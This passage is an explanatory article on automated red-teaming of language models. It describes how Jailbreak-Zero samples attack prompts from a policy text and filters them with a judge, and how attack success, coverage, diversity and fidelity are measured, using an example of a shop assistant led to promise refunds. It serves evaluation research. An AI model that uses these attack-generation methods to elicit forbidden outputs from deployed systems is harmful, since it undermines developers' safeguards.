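# Generating diverse and realistic red-teaming prompts without training the generator

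## How can a language model write safety tests without being trained to?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others can exploit them. For large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, it mostly means writing inputs that might lead a model to produce text its developer has forbidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It lists as a key advantage over benchmarks that a red team can adapt its inputs to the system under test. It also warns that failing to find faults does not show that the risk is low, because testers with limited access or resources often miss them.

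Human testers are slow, so researchers have one language model write the test inputs for another. They can train the model that writes the tests on inputs that worked, or they can leave it unchanged and adjust only its prompt or how each word of its output is picked. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies two such controls that need no training. Classifier-free guidance moves the tests' wording closer to that of real users. Seen-example reference shows the model a test that already worked and asks for one on a different topic.

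### The parts of an automated test

Suppose an online shop has a written policy that its chat assistant must not promise refunds, because only human staff may grant them. A red-teaming prompt is a customer message written to test whether the assistant will promise one anyway. The language model that writes such messages is the attack model, and the shop's assistant is the target model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, reads the assistant's reply and decides whether it breaks the policy. A message has to be tried on a model to find out whether it works, and if the target is expensive or limits queries, the tester can first use a cheaper stand-in, the surrogate model.

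The example resembles existing research. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) adapts an existing set of customer-service tasks, including retail ones. In one case, the red teamer tries to cancel a flight reservation that the rules do not allow customers to cancel. An attack counts as successful only if the agent breaks a policy, so disrupting the agent's task is not enough.

### Why one instruction yields thousands of prompts

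A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Over a hundred runs, about 44 would continue with "all" and about eight with "that". Each draw changes the probabilities for everything after it, so runs that begin with the same input soon diverge.

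This randomness is useful because a tester can give the attack model one instruction, sample it ten thousand times, and get a large pool of different prompts with no extra human effort. It also makes the target's replies harder to interpret. A target that refuses a request once may comply on the next try, so a single reply is weak evidence about a prompt.

A tester can intervene in the sampling loop in two ways without training the model. Seen-example reference changes the input text, which changes the odds indirectly, while classifier-free guidance alters the odds themselves just before the draw. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting in general changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the weights.

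### Fixed lists and written policies

Before any of this can run, someone has to define what counts as a failure, usually with a list. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, then wrote 510 harmful behaviours by hand with that summary as a guide. Of these, 400 are text only and the rest involve images. A red-teaming method takes each behaviour in turn and tries to make the target exhibit it. For the shop, such a list might have separate lines for promising a refund on a broken kettle, a late parcel and an unworn coat.

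Policy-based testing uses a written rule instead of a list of examples. Hu and colleagues write the example-based criterion as Judge(LLM(t), b) = 1, meaning that the judge finds that the target's response to prompt t exhibits behaviour b. The policy-based version replaces b with p, the written description of a whole class of forbidden output. Even if nobody put gift cards on the shop's list, a prompt about one now counts as a success if the assistant promises a refund for it.

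The policies in Hu and colleagues' experiments come from Llama Guard, a family of Meta models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They credit the 14 categories they use to Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, but that paper defines only six. The 14 come from a later version, whose model card, Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists 13 hazards from a taxonomy by the industry consortium MLCommons and adds one for abuse of code interpreters. Each category has a short written definition. "Specialized Advice", for example, covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, along with statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe. The original model already took its policies as part of its input, and Inan and colleagues report success with new policies supplied only as text, without further training, so a change of policy can begin with an edit to that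 text.

Hu and colleagues give several reasons for preferring policies. No fixed list covers every real risk, and extending one is slow when the definition of harmful content keeps changing. A developer may also train a model to refuse exactly the behaviours on a public list, in which case a better refusal rate might reflect memorisation rather than safety, though Hu and colleagues did not measure this. In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that static benchmarks measure memorisation rather than generalisation, and that they are costly and soon out of date. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, so they set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbade anyone to tune an attack or a defence on the test set. But this rule works only if developers follow it, and it doesn't address risks missing from the list.

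Lists still have the advantage that two laboratories can run the same one. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, which made the results essentially impossible to compare. With a common list, they could test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) explains that a benchmark samples from a declared distribution, so others can repeat the measurement, whereas open-ended red teaming changes the distribution as it finds new failures. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats adaptive red teaming as a complement to benchmarks, which seems right. Even Hu and colleagues use 200 HarmBench behaviours to compare their method with its rivals.

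Policies can also be too coarse. Lu and colleagues argue that automated red teaming generally probes at random, without breaking the policy into parts, so a tester can't tell which clauses the prompts have tested. If the shop's policy forbids promises of refunds, store credit and free replacements, a thousand prompts that produce refund promises still leave the shop not knowing whether the model would promise store credit. Lu and colleagues translate each policy into logical rules and generate tests from those, much as software testers derive test cases from a program's specification. Every test then traces back to a clause. Jailbreak-Zero has no such step, so the spread of its prompts depends on sampling.

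### The first comparison of prompting with training

The idea of using one language model to test another owes much to Perez, Huang and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They used the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write opening questions for a chatbot, which was Gopher itself with a conversational prompt. They also trained a smaller classifier to flag offensive replies.

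The simplest method in "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" was zero-shot generation, in which the attack model gets a short instruction and no examples. The researchers sampled half a million questions this way, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. For few-shot generation, they added five earlier questions to the instruction each time, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied. They then trained the attack model, first on the questions that had worked (supervised learning) and then by rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew (reinforcement learning). Supervised learning did roughly as well as the few-shot method but gave less varied questions. At its most aggressive setting, reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained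 the same word.

In 2022, prompting with a few examples had already matched one kind of training on success and beaten it on variety. Prompting was also easy to redirect, since Perez and colleagues usually needed only a few minutes to find an instruction for a new kind of failure. They acknowledged that an attack model has its own biases about what is likely, so it writes too often about some topics and too rarely about others. Their remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of test cases, so that even a neglected topic should appear somewhere.

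### Sampling many prompts and keeping a few

Jailbreak-Zero also uses the zero-shot method and relies on volume, but it adds a stricter filter. The attack model receives only the text of a policy and a request for a prompt that might lead to a violation, with no guidance on how to write one. Hu and colleagues leave out the human-devised tactics that earlier systems often supplied, because such tactics can stop working as policies change. They sample thousands of proposals in parallel instead of revising each one over several rounds.

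The target or a surrogate then answers each proposal m = 5 times, independently. The judge labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the proposal's score is the number of unsafe answers. Only proposals that score 5 count as successful. In the shop example, a message succeeds if the assistant promises a refund in all five replies. Hu and colleagues chose five as a compromise, since more answers would make the score more reliable but take more computation.

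The filter rejects many prompts that often produce violations. If a prompt has a 50% chance of producing a violation each time, and the answers are independent, it passes about 3% of the time. At 90%, it passes about 59% of the time. Most surviving prompts are therefore ones that almost always produce a violation. The set will almost never include a fault that appears in one conversation out of five, though a shop with many customers would want to know about it.

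The set-up differs somewhat between the two kinds of test:

| | Tests on written policies | Tests on HarmBench behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Attack model | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Proposals | 20,000 per policy | 1,000 per behaviour |
| Models that answer the proposals | Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 RR 8B, as surrogates |
| Answers per proposal | 5 | 5 from each surrogate |
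| Judge of those answers | Llama Guard 3 8B | HarmBench's own classifier |
| What survives | Proposals with 5 unsafe answers out of 5 | The 30 best-scoring proposals, which then go to the target |

Gemma is Google's family of open models and Llama is Meta's. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Twenty thousand proposals with five answers each make 100,000 answers per policy, or 1.4 million for all 14 policies. Using surrogates also assumes that a prompt that works on one model will work on another, which Hu and colleagues report is true in most cases.

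The results depend on the judge's accuracy. On Meta's internal English test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe responses. If such errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be about one in ten million, but five answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the judge may well repeat its mistake. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a prompt generator against a classifier of false statements, and the generator learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled false. Jailbreak-Zero's zero-shot version does not train against its judge, so the pressure to exploit the judge's errors is weaker, but a search through 20,000 proposals will still pick out those on which the judge errs. Meta adds that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends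 more complex systems where those categories matter most. Llama Guard 3 is also a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so in the policy experiments the judge and the target share a base model and possibly some blind spots.

### What "training-free" covers

A method is training-free, in the sense that matters for these two controls, if it changes what the attack model writes through its input or its sampling and leaves its weights alone. By that definition the basic pipeline qualifies, and so does seen-example reference, which only adds an earlier prompt to the instruction. (Hu and colleagues file the latter under "zero-shot", although Jurafsky and Martin would call prompting with examples few-shot.)

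Classifier-free guidance qualifies too, but more loosely, because someone has to train a second model whose word choices resemble those of real users. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters for this purpose, about a hundredth the size of the attack model. The fine-tuning takes little compute. Unlike training the attack model on its successes against one target, it concerns only how users write, so a tester should be able to reuse the result when the target or policy changes. But it requires a collection of real user prompts, which a new product may not have. The judge is also a fine-tuned model, and the attack model can follow instructions because its developer trained it to.

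How much steering the attack model needs, if any, depends on what the prompts are for. Hu and colleagues name three uses. A developer who wants to discover risks needs successful prompts under as many policies as possible, and odd wording does little harm. Data for safety training should cover a wide range of topics, because a model trained on a thousand similar prompts about broken kettles may learn to refuse refunds for kettles but still promise them for coats. A shop that wants to estimate how often its assistant will break the policy in live use needs prompts that read like its customers' messages, because a high failure rate on sentences no customer would type is a poor guide to the rate in live use.

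## How are attack success, coverage and diversity counted?

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that work, but researchers differ on what counts as one attack and how often it has to work. Hu and colleagues use two definitions in the same paper. Their HarmBench tests count listed behaviours, and a behaviour is a success if any of its 30 selected prompts, each tried once, draws a harmful reply. They report 99.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is 199 of the 200 behaviours. Their policy tests count individual proposals, and a proposal must succeed in all five tries.

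### One set of prompts, three rates

Suppose the shop lists ten promises that its assistant must not make, such as a refund on a broken kettle or a late parcel, and has 30 test messages for each. It sends the messages to two assistants. Assistant A makes the forbidden promise one time in ten, whichever message it receives. Assistant B always makes it in reply to three of the 30 messages and never to the other 27.

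| How the shop counts success | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Per message, one reply each | 10% | 10% |
| Per listed promise, if any of its 30 messages works | 96% | 100% |
| Per message, only if five replies out of five break the policy | 0.001% | 10% |

If A's replies are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 messages works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The chance that a given message works five times in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Both assistants make a forbidden promise in a tenth of their replies and could cost the shop the same amount, but a test that requires a message to work five times out of five would miss almost all of A's failures.

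Hu and colleagues report a similar gap, with an ASR of 100% for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench behaviours and an average of 21.1% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B on policies. Because one rate was measured on behaviours and the other on policies, they don't show that the later model is five times safer.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Its analogy for a failure of coherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample would not fix this flaw.

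The main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and an older method, GCG, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation drew 392 replies to each request (eight under each of 49 sampling settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, whereas GCG drew only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is about 98%, so much of the difference could come from the number of tries.

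To check, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 replies per request at every sampling setting. The one-reply success rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as sampling became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance of success where they had almost none before, and a small chance per reply is often enough to produce at least one success in 49.

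Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each under very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an "at least one success" rate should show that the method beats repeating the unmodified request.

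Hu and colleagues' any-of-30 rate is of this kind. They reran two rival methods with equal numbers of attack-model queries, and again with equal numbers of tokens, which controls for the effort spent writing prompts. But their baselines don't include sending each HarmBench behaviour to the target 30 times unchanged. On GPT-4o, repetition would probably do much worse than 99.5%, since four of the purpose-built methods they list stay below 45%. On weaker targets, it might account for more of the result.

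The denominator of the policy-based rate is the set of proposals the attack model wrote, so the rate depends on the attack model as well as the target. Targets can still be compared if they all receive the same proposals, as when Hu and colleagues find average rates of 21.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 28.4% for Mistral 7B. Comparisons between policies are much weaker. If the ASR is 40% for one policy and 5% for another, the target may be better defended on the second, or the attack model may just write weaker prompts about it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They would accept the comparison if both sets of prompts came from real use, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of violation happens in practice, which is one reason to care about fidelity.

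### How often the judge is right

Even two rates with the same definition can differ because of the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose two assistants each break the policy in half of their replies. If the judge catches 90% of one assistant's violations and flags 30% of its harmless replies, the measured rate is 60%. If the corresponding figures for the other assistant are 76% and 16%, its measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, so its overall accuracy gives no hint of the problem. In the shop, this could happen if one assistant likes to write "I'm sure we can sort this out" and the judge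 tends to read that as a promise.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

Hu and colleagues had people check two of their judges. One was GPT-4o, which judged replies from the proprietary targets and was also one of those targets. Two people independently reviewed 475 replies that it had labelled successful, and rejected any reply that either of them found harmless. This left 389 confirmed replies (81.9%). The judge's errors had little effect under the any-of-30 rule, because all 199 behaviours it had marked as successful still had at least one confirmed reply. The figure of 199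 matches the result for GPT-4o as a target, which suggests that it covers GPT-4o and not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose 96.0% would be 192 behaviours.

False alarms matter more in the policy experiments, where each proposal stands alone. Reviewers there read the replies to 140 prompts for which the judge, Llama Guard 3, had labelled all five replies unsafe, and they confirmed 118 prompts (84.3%). This check was lenient, because reviewers confirmed a prompt if they found even one of its five replies harmful. Suppose a message draws one real refund promise and four polite refusals, and the judge flags all five. Reviewers would confirm the message, although it should have failed as an attack under the study's five-out-of-five rule. The 118 confirmed prompts could have drawn anywhere from 118 to 590 harmful replies, so between 17% and 84% of the judge's 700 unsafe labels were right.

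The other 22 prompts each drew five replies that the judge flagged and no reviewer confirmed. So the judge repeats its mistakes on the same prompt, and asking for five replies gives less protection against them than it seems to. The sample of 140 also leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points. The reviewers read only prompts that had passed, so the check can't measure how many violations Llama Guard 3 missed.

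*Inverting the Shield* shows how much results can vary with the judge. Lu and colleagues applied five judges to POLARIS, their system for generating tests from policy clauses, and to several baselines. On Llama 2, HarmBench's classifier counted 11,055 successes for an automated baseline, while each of the other four judges counted between 16 and 25. The counts for POLARIS on that target ranged from 148 to 1,678. Lu and colleagues say that POLARIS leads whichever judge they use, which is true on most targets, but on Llama 2 it comes first with only one of the five.

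Lu and colleagues report the number of successes instead of a rate because they aim to expose as many failures as possible. A count grows with the number of tests, so comparisons are fair only when each method runs the same number. They matched the number for the automated baseline, but fixed benchmarks could not match the 28,660 queries that POLARIS produced in a single batch.

### Coverage and the uniqueness rule

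A generator can reach a high attack success rate (ASR) by repeating one kind of attack. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts unique attacks as well as reporting the ASR. Its trained generator found 134 unique attacks at an ASR of 92%, while the method it builds on found 17.

Hu and colleagues handle the problem with coverage, the share of policies for which the attack model found enough distinct successful prompts within a fixed budget. They define it as

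Coverage = (1 / PL) × Σₚ Σₗ 1(xₚ,ₗ > N).

P is the number of policies and L is the number of languages, so the English-only experiments have P = 14 and L = 1. xₚ,ₗ is the number of unique successful prompts for policy p in language l, and 1(…) is one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. With a budget of 10,000 proposals and N = 1,000, a policy counts as covered when its ASR is above 10% after duplicates are removed.

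Hu and colleagues identify duplicate prompts by comparing each prompt's bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens) with those of earlier successes. They use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct bigrams two prompts share divided by the number that occur in either. A prompt is unique if its similarity to every earlier success is below 1/3, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples. Two prompts of equal length with a similarity of 1/3 share half of their bigrams.

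Take three messages to the shop, and treat each word as a token:

- "Can you promise a refund for my broken kettle"
- "Can you promise a refund for my late parcel"
- "My kettle arrived cracked so confirm I get my money back"

The first two messages have eight bigrams each and share six, so their similarity is 6/10. The rule therefore counts the parcel message as a duplicate of the kettle message, although it concerns a different problem. The third message, about the cracked kettle, shares no bigrams with the other two, so it counts as unique, although it makes the same request as the first. Hu and colleagues designed the rule to catch copies with small edits, and it does, but it doesn't reliably show whether a prompt raises anything new.

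The 10% threshold makes coverage sensitive to small changes in ASR near 10%. If a policy's ASR rises from 9.9% to 10.1%, coverage goes up by 1/14, or 7.1 percentage points. In a run of 20,000 proposals, that takes 40 extra successes, and chance alone can produce such a difference between two runs. A further rise in ASR from 10.1% to 60% doesn't change coverage. The judge's errors can also change which policies count as covered. If 84.3% of successes are genuine for every policy, a measured ASR of 11% is really about 9.3%, which is below the threshold.

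With 14 policies, coverage can take only 15 values. The basic method's 64.3% is nine policies out of 14, and a difference of seven points between two methods is a difference of one policy. (Hu and colleagues list 85.9% for some of their trained generators, which must be a slip for 85.7%, or 12 policies.)

The budget is also inconsistent. The definition assumes 10,000 proposals per policy, but the experiments use 20,000 and keep the 10% threshold, so a policy needs more than 2,000 successes instead of 1,000. A policy with 1,500 unique successes would count as covered under the formula with N = 1,000 but not under the 10% threshold. Doubling the budget also makes the percentage harder to reach, because each new prompt has to differ from a longer list of earlier ones. This doesn't matter much when every method in a comparison has the same budget, but it makes coverage figures from different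 papers hard to compare. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds by hand and don't claim that they are the best for every purpose.

### Counting topics

A policy counts as fully covered once enough prompts with different wording have succeeded, even if they all concern the same topic. For diversity, Hu and colleagues try to count topics. They take up to 1,000 successful prompts for a policy and use the model Qwen3 Embedding 8B to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, then groups prompts that lie close together. Two prompts are neighbours if the distance between their embeddings is at most a chosen value, ε. A prompt with enough neighbours starts a cluster, and its neighbours join it. If any of these also has enough neighbours, its neighbours join too. Prompts in no cluster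 are outliers. The number of topics is the number of clusters plus the number of outliers, and the diversity score is the average number of topics over all policies.

Suppose ten messages to the shop have succeeded. Four are about broken kettles, three about late parcels, one about a gift card and one about an unworn coat, and the last is a jumble of half-finished sentences. If the algorithm finds a kettle cluster and a parcel cluster and leaves the other three messages as outliers, the count is 2 + 3 = 5.

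An incoherent prompt can count as a topic of its own because it tends to lie far from everything else. Each new one can therefore add a full point to the score, as much as a cluster of 400 messages about kettles. Requiring five unsafe replies should remove most nonsense. But the judge check found no confirmed violation for 22 of 140 prompts, and any such prompt that lies far from the others still adds to the count.

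The result also depends on ε. All ten messages merge into one topic if ε is large enough, and become ten outliers, for a score of ten, if it is small enough. Clusters can also grow through chains of similar messages. A message about a broken toaster might connect complaints about broken kettles to complaints about late toasters, which then connect to complaints about late parcels, so that they all count as one topic. Hu and colleagues use ε = 0.3 and say that the best value depends on the task.

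Hu and colleagues answer this concern by repeating the count with a range of ε values for two fine-tuned generators, one of them trained on data chosen for variety. The number of topics changed, but that generator always scored higher. This is reassuring for large differences, such as the one between the two generators' scores of 346.4 and 181.9 at ε = 0.3. It's weaker support for smaller ones, such as the gap between 196.1 for the basic method and 225.3 with seen-example reference, because they didn't repeat the test for that pair.

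The number of successes also affects the count. With 20,000 proposals, a policy needs an ASR of at least 5% to supply the full 1,000 prompts, and below that the algorithm uses all the successes there are. If a change to the attack model cuts the successes for a difficult policy from 800 to 400 without changing the mix of topics, some rare topics will drop out and the score will fall. Classifier-free guidance lowers the ASR, so it may lose some diversity because there are fewer prompts to count. Seen-example reference also lowers the ASR, so its higher topic count can't be a result of having more prompts. Ecologists comparing numbers of species often deal with a similar problem by first drawing equal-sized samples from each site. Drawing, say, 200 successes per policy for every method would do the same here.

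Hu and colleagues try the same proposals on eight targets and say that diversity and fidelity stay the same because the prompts do. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of diversity, which counts topics among successful prompts, because different prompts succeed on different targets. Diversity would stay the same only if they had counted topics among all proposals.

### Other ways to measure variety

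Researchers can measure diversity in several ways, many of which handle rewording poorly. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark of how varied language models' answers are, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) warn that measures based on shared word sequences or embeddings can exaggerate trivial differences such as paraphrase and miss important differences in meaning. The measures below differ in how readily they count a reworded prompt as a new one.

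| Measure | What it computes | Can rewording look like variety? |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram uniqueness | Number of successes that share few word pairs with earlier ones | Yes, easily |
| Self-BLEU | Average overlap in short word sequences between each prompt and all the others (low means varied) | Yes, easily |
| Mean cosine distance | Average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of prompts | To some extent |
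| DBSCAN topic count | Number of clusters plus outliers | Yes, if ε is small |
| Greedy clustering | Number of prompts left after dropping any that is too similar to one already kept | Yes, if only near-identical prompts count as similar |
| Trained equivalence classifier | Number of groups whose members a trained model considers equivalent | Only when the model misjudges a pair |
| Clause coverage | Share of a policy's clauses with at least one test | No |
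| Density-weighted coverage | Weighted share of a reference set that has a generated prompt nearby | Hardly |

Self-BLEU, like the bigram rule, misses paraphrases. The two kettle messages above share no word pair, so they score as almost entirely different. Embeddings should place them close together, which is why mean cosine distance handles paraphrase better. But a set that covers fewer topics can have a higher mean distance, and so score as more diverse. Suppose prompts on the same topic are 0.05 apart. A set split evenly between two topics that lie 0.8 apart has a mean distance of about 0.43, while a set spread evenly over ten topics that lie 0.4 apart has a mean of about 0.37.

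Greedy clustering avoids this because it produces a count. It goes through the prompts one by one and keeps a prompt only if it is far enough from every prompt already kept. Unlike DBSCAN, it doesn't link chains of similar prompts, but the result depends on the threshold and the order of the prompts, and an incoherent prompt still adds one to the count.

Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard, used 1,000 to train a classifier, and tested it on the remaining 100. It agreed with people on 79% of the test pairs according to the main text, but 71.0% according to an appendix. Both give the same F1 score of 0.811 (a combined measure of false matches and missed ones), which on 100 pairs is consistent with 79 correct classifications but not 71. The classifier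 separated equivalent from different pairs much better than the standard text-similarity scores they tried.

To count distinct answers, Zhang and colleagues compare each new answer with one random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that the classifier considers equivalent, and otherwise starts a new one. They apply this to ten answers at a time. With hundreds of groups, there would be many more chances for a wrong match. If the classifier had a 20% chance of wrongly matching an answer to each existing group, and these errors were independent, then with ten groups it would misplace 89% of the answers that belong in a new group. The real error rate is probably lower for answers on plainly different subjects. Red teaming would also need new labels, because the classifier would have to judge whether two prompts expose the same fault. The shop might call two messages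 equivalent if a fix for one would also fix the other.

Lu and colleagues' clause coverage is the share of a policy's clauses for which the generator has written at least one violating query. Rewording a query doesn't raise it, so a thousand versions of the kettle message would cover only the refund clause of the shop's policy. POLARIS reaches 100% on all 13 policy sources in their results, while HarmBench's behaviours cover about 77% of the clauses in OpenAI's policy and about the same share of Anthropic's. But POLARIS generates its queries from the clauses, so a perfect score mainly confirms that it works as designed. Clause coverage also counts queries that fail. If the shop sent one message per clause and its assistant refused them all, clause coverage would be 100%, whereas Hu and colleagues' coverage would be zero.

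Density-weighted coverage compares a generated set with an existing benchmark. A benchmark prompt counts as covered if some generated prompt lies within a distance τ of it. Each benchmark prompt has a weight proportional to its distance from its 15th-nearest neighbour in the benchmark, so covering an isolated prompt raises the score more than covering one with many near-copies. A matching novelty score gives the weighted share of generated prompts that have no benchmark prompt nearby. The results depend heavily on τ but little on the number of neighbours. POLARIS covers 8.9% of SOS-Bench, a benchmark of scientific hazards, at τ = 0.4, 54.2% at 0.5 and 94.9% at 0.6. Incoherent prompts influence the novelty score even more than the DBSCAN count, because a generated prompt that resembles nothing else receives a large weight and almost always counts as new.

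## How is resemblance to real users measured, and what does it show?

Fidelity is how closely generated prompts match a chosen reference set. Incoherent prompts can raise a diversity score but should lower fidelity. Hu and colleagues use messages from real chatbot users as the reference set and measure closeness with perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well.

### Perplexity and the fidelity score

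The perplexity of a text under a language model π is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σₖ log π(xₖ₊₁ | x₁:ₖ)),

where π(xₖ₊₁ | x₁:ₖ) is the probability the model gives to the next token after reading the earlier ones, and N is the number of tokens it has to predict. This equals one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities.

Suppose a customer writes "Can I get a refund" and each word is one token. Given the words before each one, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "I", 0.1 to "get", 0.2 to "a" and 0.01 to "refund". The four probabilities multiply to 0.0001, their geometric mean is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If the last word were "llama", with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise to 100, so a single unlikely word can sharply raise the perplexity of a short message.

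Under an ordinary language model, an encyclopedia article may well have a lower perplexity than a customer's complaint. Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tune GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Under this model they compute the perplexity of the real prompts, PPL_D, and of the generated prompts for each policy, PPLₚ. The fidelity score is the average ratio over the P policies:

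Fidelity = (1/P) Σₚ PPL_D / PPLₚ.

If the real prompts have a perplexity of 30 and the generated prompts for one policy have a perplexity of 63, the ratio for that policy is 30/63, or about 0.476. Jailbreak-Zero's basic method scores 0.475 overall, so its prompts have about twice the perplexity of real ones.

Because the score averages ratios, the policies with the most predictable prompts count most. If PPL_D is 30, two policies with perplexities of 40 and 120 have ratios of 0.75 and 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Two policies with perplexities of 60 would get the same score, although the first pair's mean perplexity is 80. The formula also doesn't specify how to combine the perplexities of prompts within a policy. Suppose a policy has 99 prompts with a perplexity of 60 and a garbled one of the same length with a perplexity of 5,000. If PPLₚ is the mean of the hundred perplexities, it is 109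 and the ratio is 0.27. If the tester pools all the tokens instead, PPLₚ is 63 and the ratio is 0.48.

### Predictable text and realistic text

Bland text can score above 1. If the attack model wrote only "Hello, can you help me with something?" and that message had a perplexity of 15, the score would be 30/15, or 2. Above 1, a higher score means less realistic prompts, because they are more predictable than real users' messages. Hu and colleagues report no score above 0.553, so in their experiments a lower perplexity still brings the generated prompts closer to the real average.

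A generator can match the average perplexity of real messages, however, without writing like any real user. If half of all customers write messages with a perplexity of 10 and the other half write messages of the same length with a perplexity of 90, the pooled perplexity is 30. A generator whose every message has a perplexity of 30 would score exactly 1, though no customer writes like that. Length also affects the score, because words late in a long text are usually easier to predict when the model has more context. A polished paragraph about a broken kettle may therefore score better than the six hurried words a customer would type.

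The score also reflects both style and subject matter. A model fine-tuned on everyday prompts will give low probabilities to words that rarely occur in them, so even a real user's harmful request may have a high perplexity. Prompts on a forbidden topic may therefore never reach 1, however natural their wording. A tester could find out how much of the gap between 0.475 and 1 comes from subject matter by scoring real harmful requests with the same model.

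### Whose messages ShareGPT contains

ShareGPT consists of conversations that people chose to share, probably because they found them impressive, funny or useful. Few people would publish a chat in which they had asked for help with a crime. Hu and colleagues describe the collection as English-only and measure fidelity only for English prompts. ShareGPT users were also talking to a general-purpose assistant, whereas a shop's customers may write shorter messages, with order numbers and less explanation.

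People who ask a chatbot for something harmful may write differently from everyone else, so even a perfect sample of ordinary prompts might not represent them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares HarmBench and AdvBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On a similarity measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. A measure based on embeddings gave nearly the same result (0.19 and 0.055). The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, but they might still resemble real attacks. Testing this would require a large public collection of real adversarial messages, and the paper identifies none.

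The same gap limits what resemblance to ShareGPT can show. A prompt that reads like an average ChatGPT message could be a poor imitation of what the rare user who wants something forbidden would write. But some violations start with innocent requests, such as a customer asking what happens if a parcel is late, and an ordinary reference set is a better guide for those.

Hu and colleagues partly answer these objections. They say the approach extends to other languages, and nothing in the formula ties it to ShareGPT, so the shop could fine-tune the scoring model on its own customers' messages. They also report that their conclusions held when they computed fidelity with Gemma 3 270M instead of GPT-2. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one scoring model, but it doesn't test the choice of reference data. The Gemma check is also weak support for classifier-free guidance, because the user-prompt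 model that steers the wording is a fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M. Prompts steered towards one model's word choices should score well when a closely related model does the scoring.

### Closeness to a single prompt

Instead of comparing generated prompts with a whole population, a tester can compare each one with a particular reference prompt. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, do this with a system called DART. It turns a reference prompt P into an embedding, shifts the embedding slightly, and converts the result back into text, P′. They train it to find the shift that makes the target's reply most harmful, subject to

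dist(P, P′) ≤ ε,

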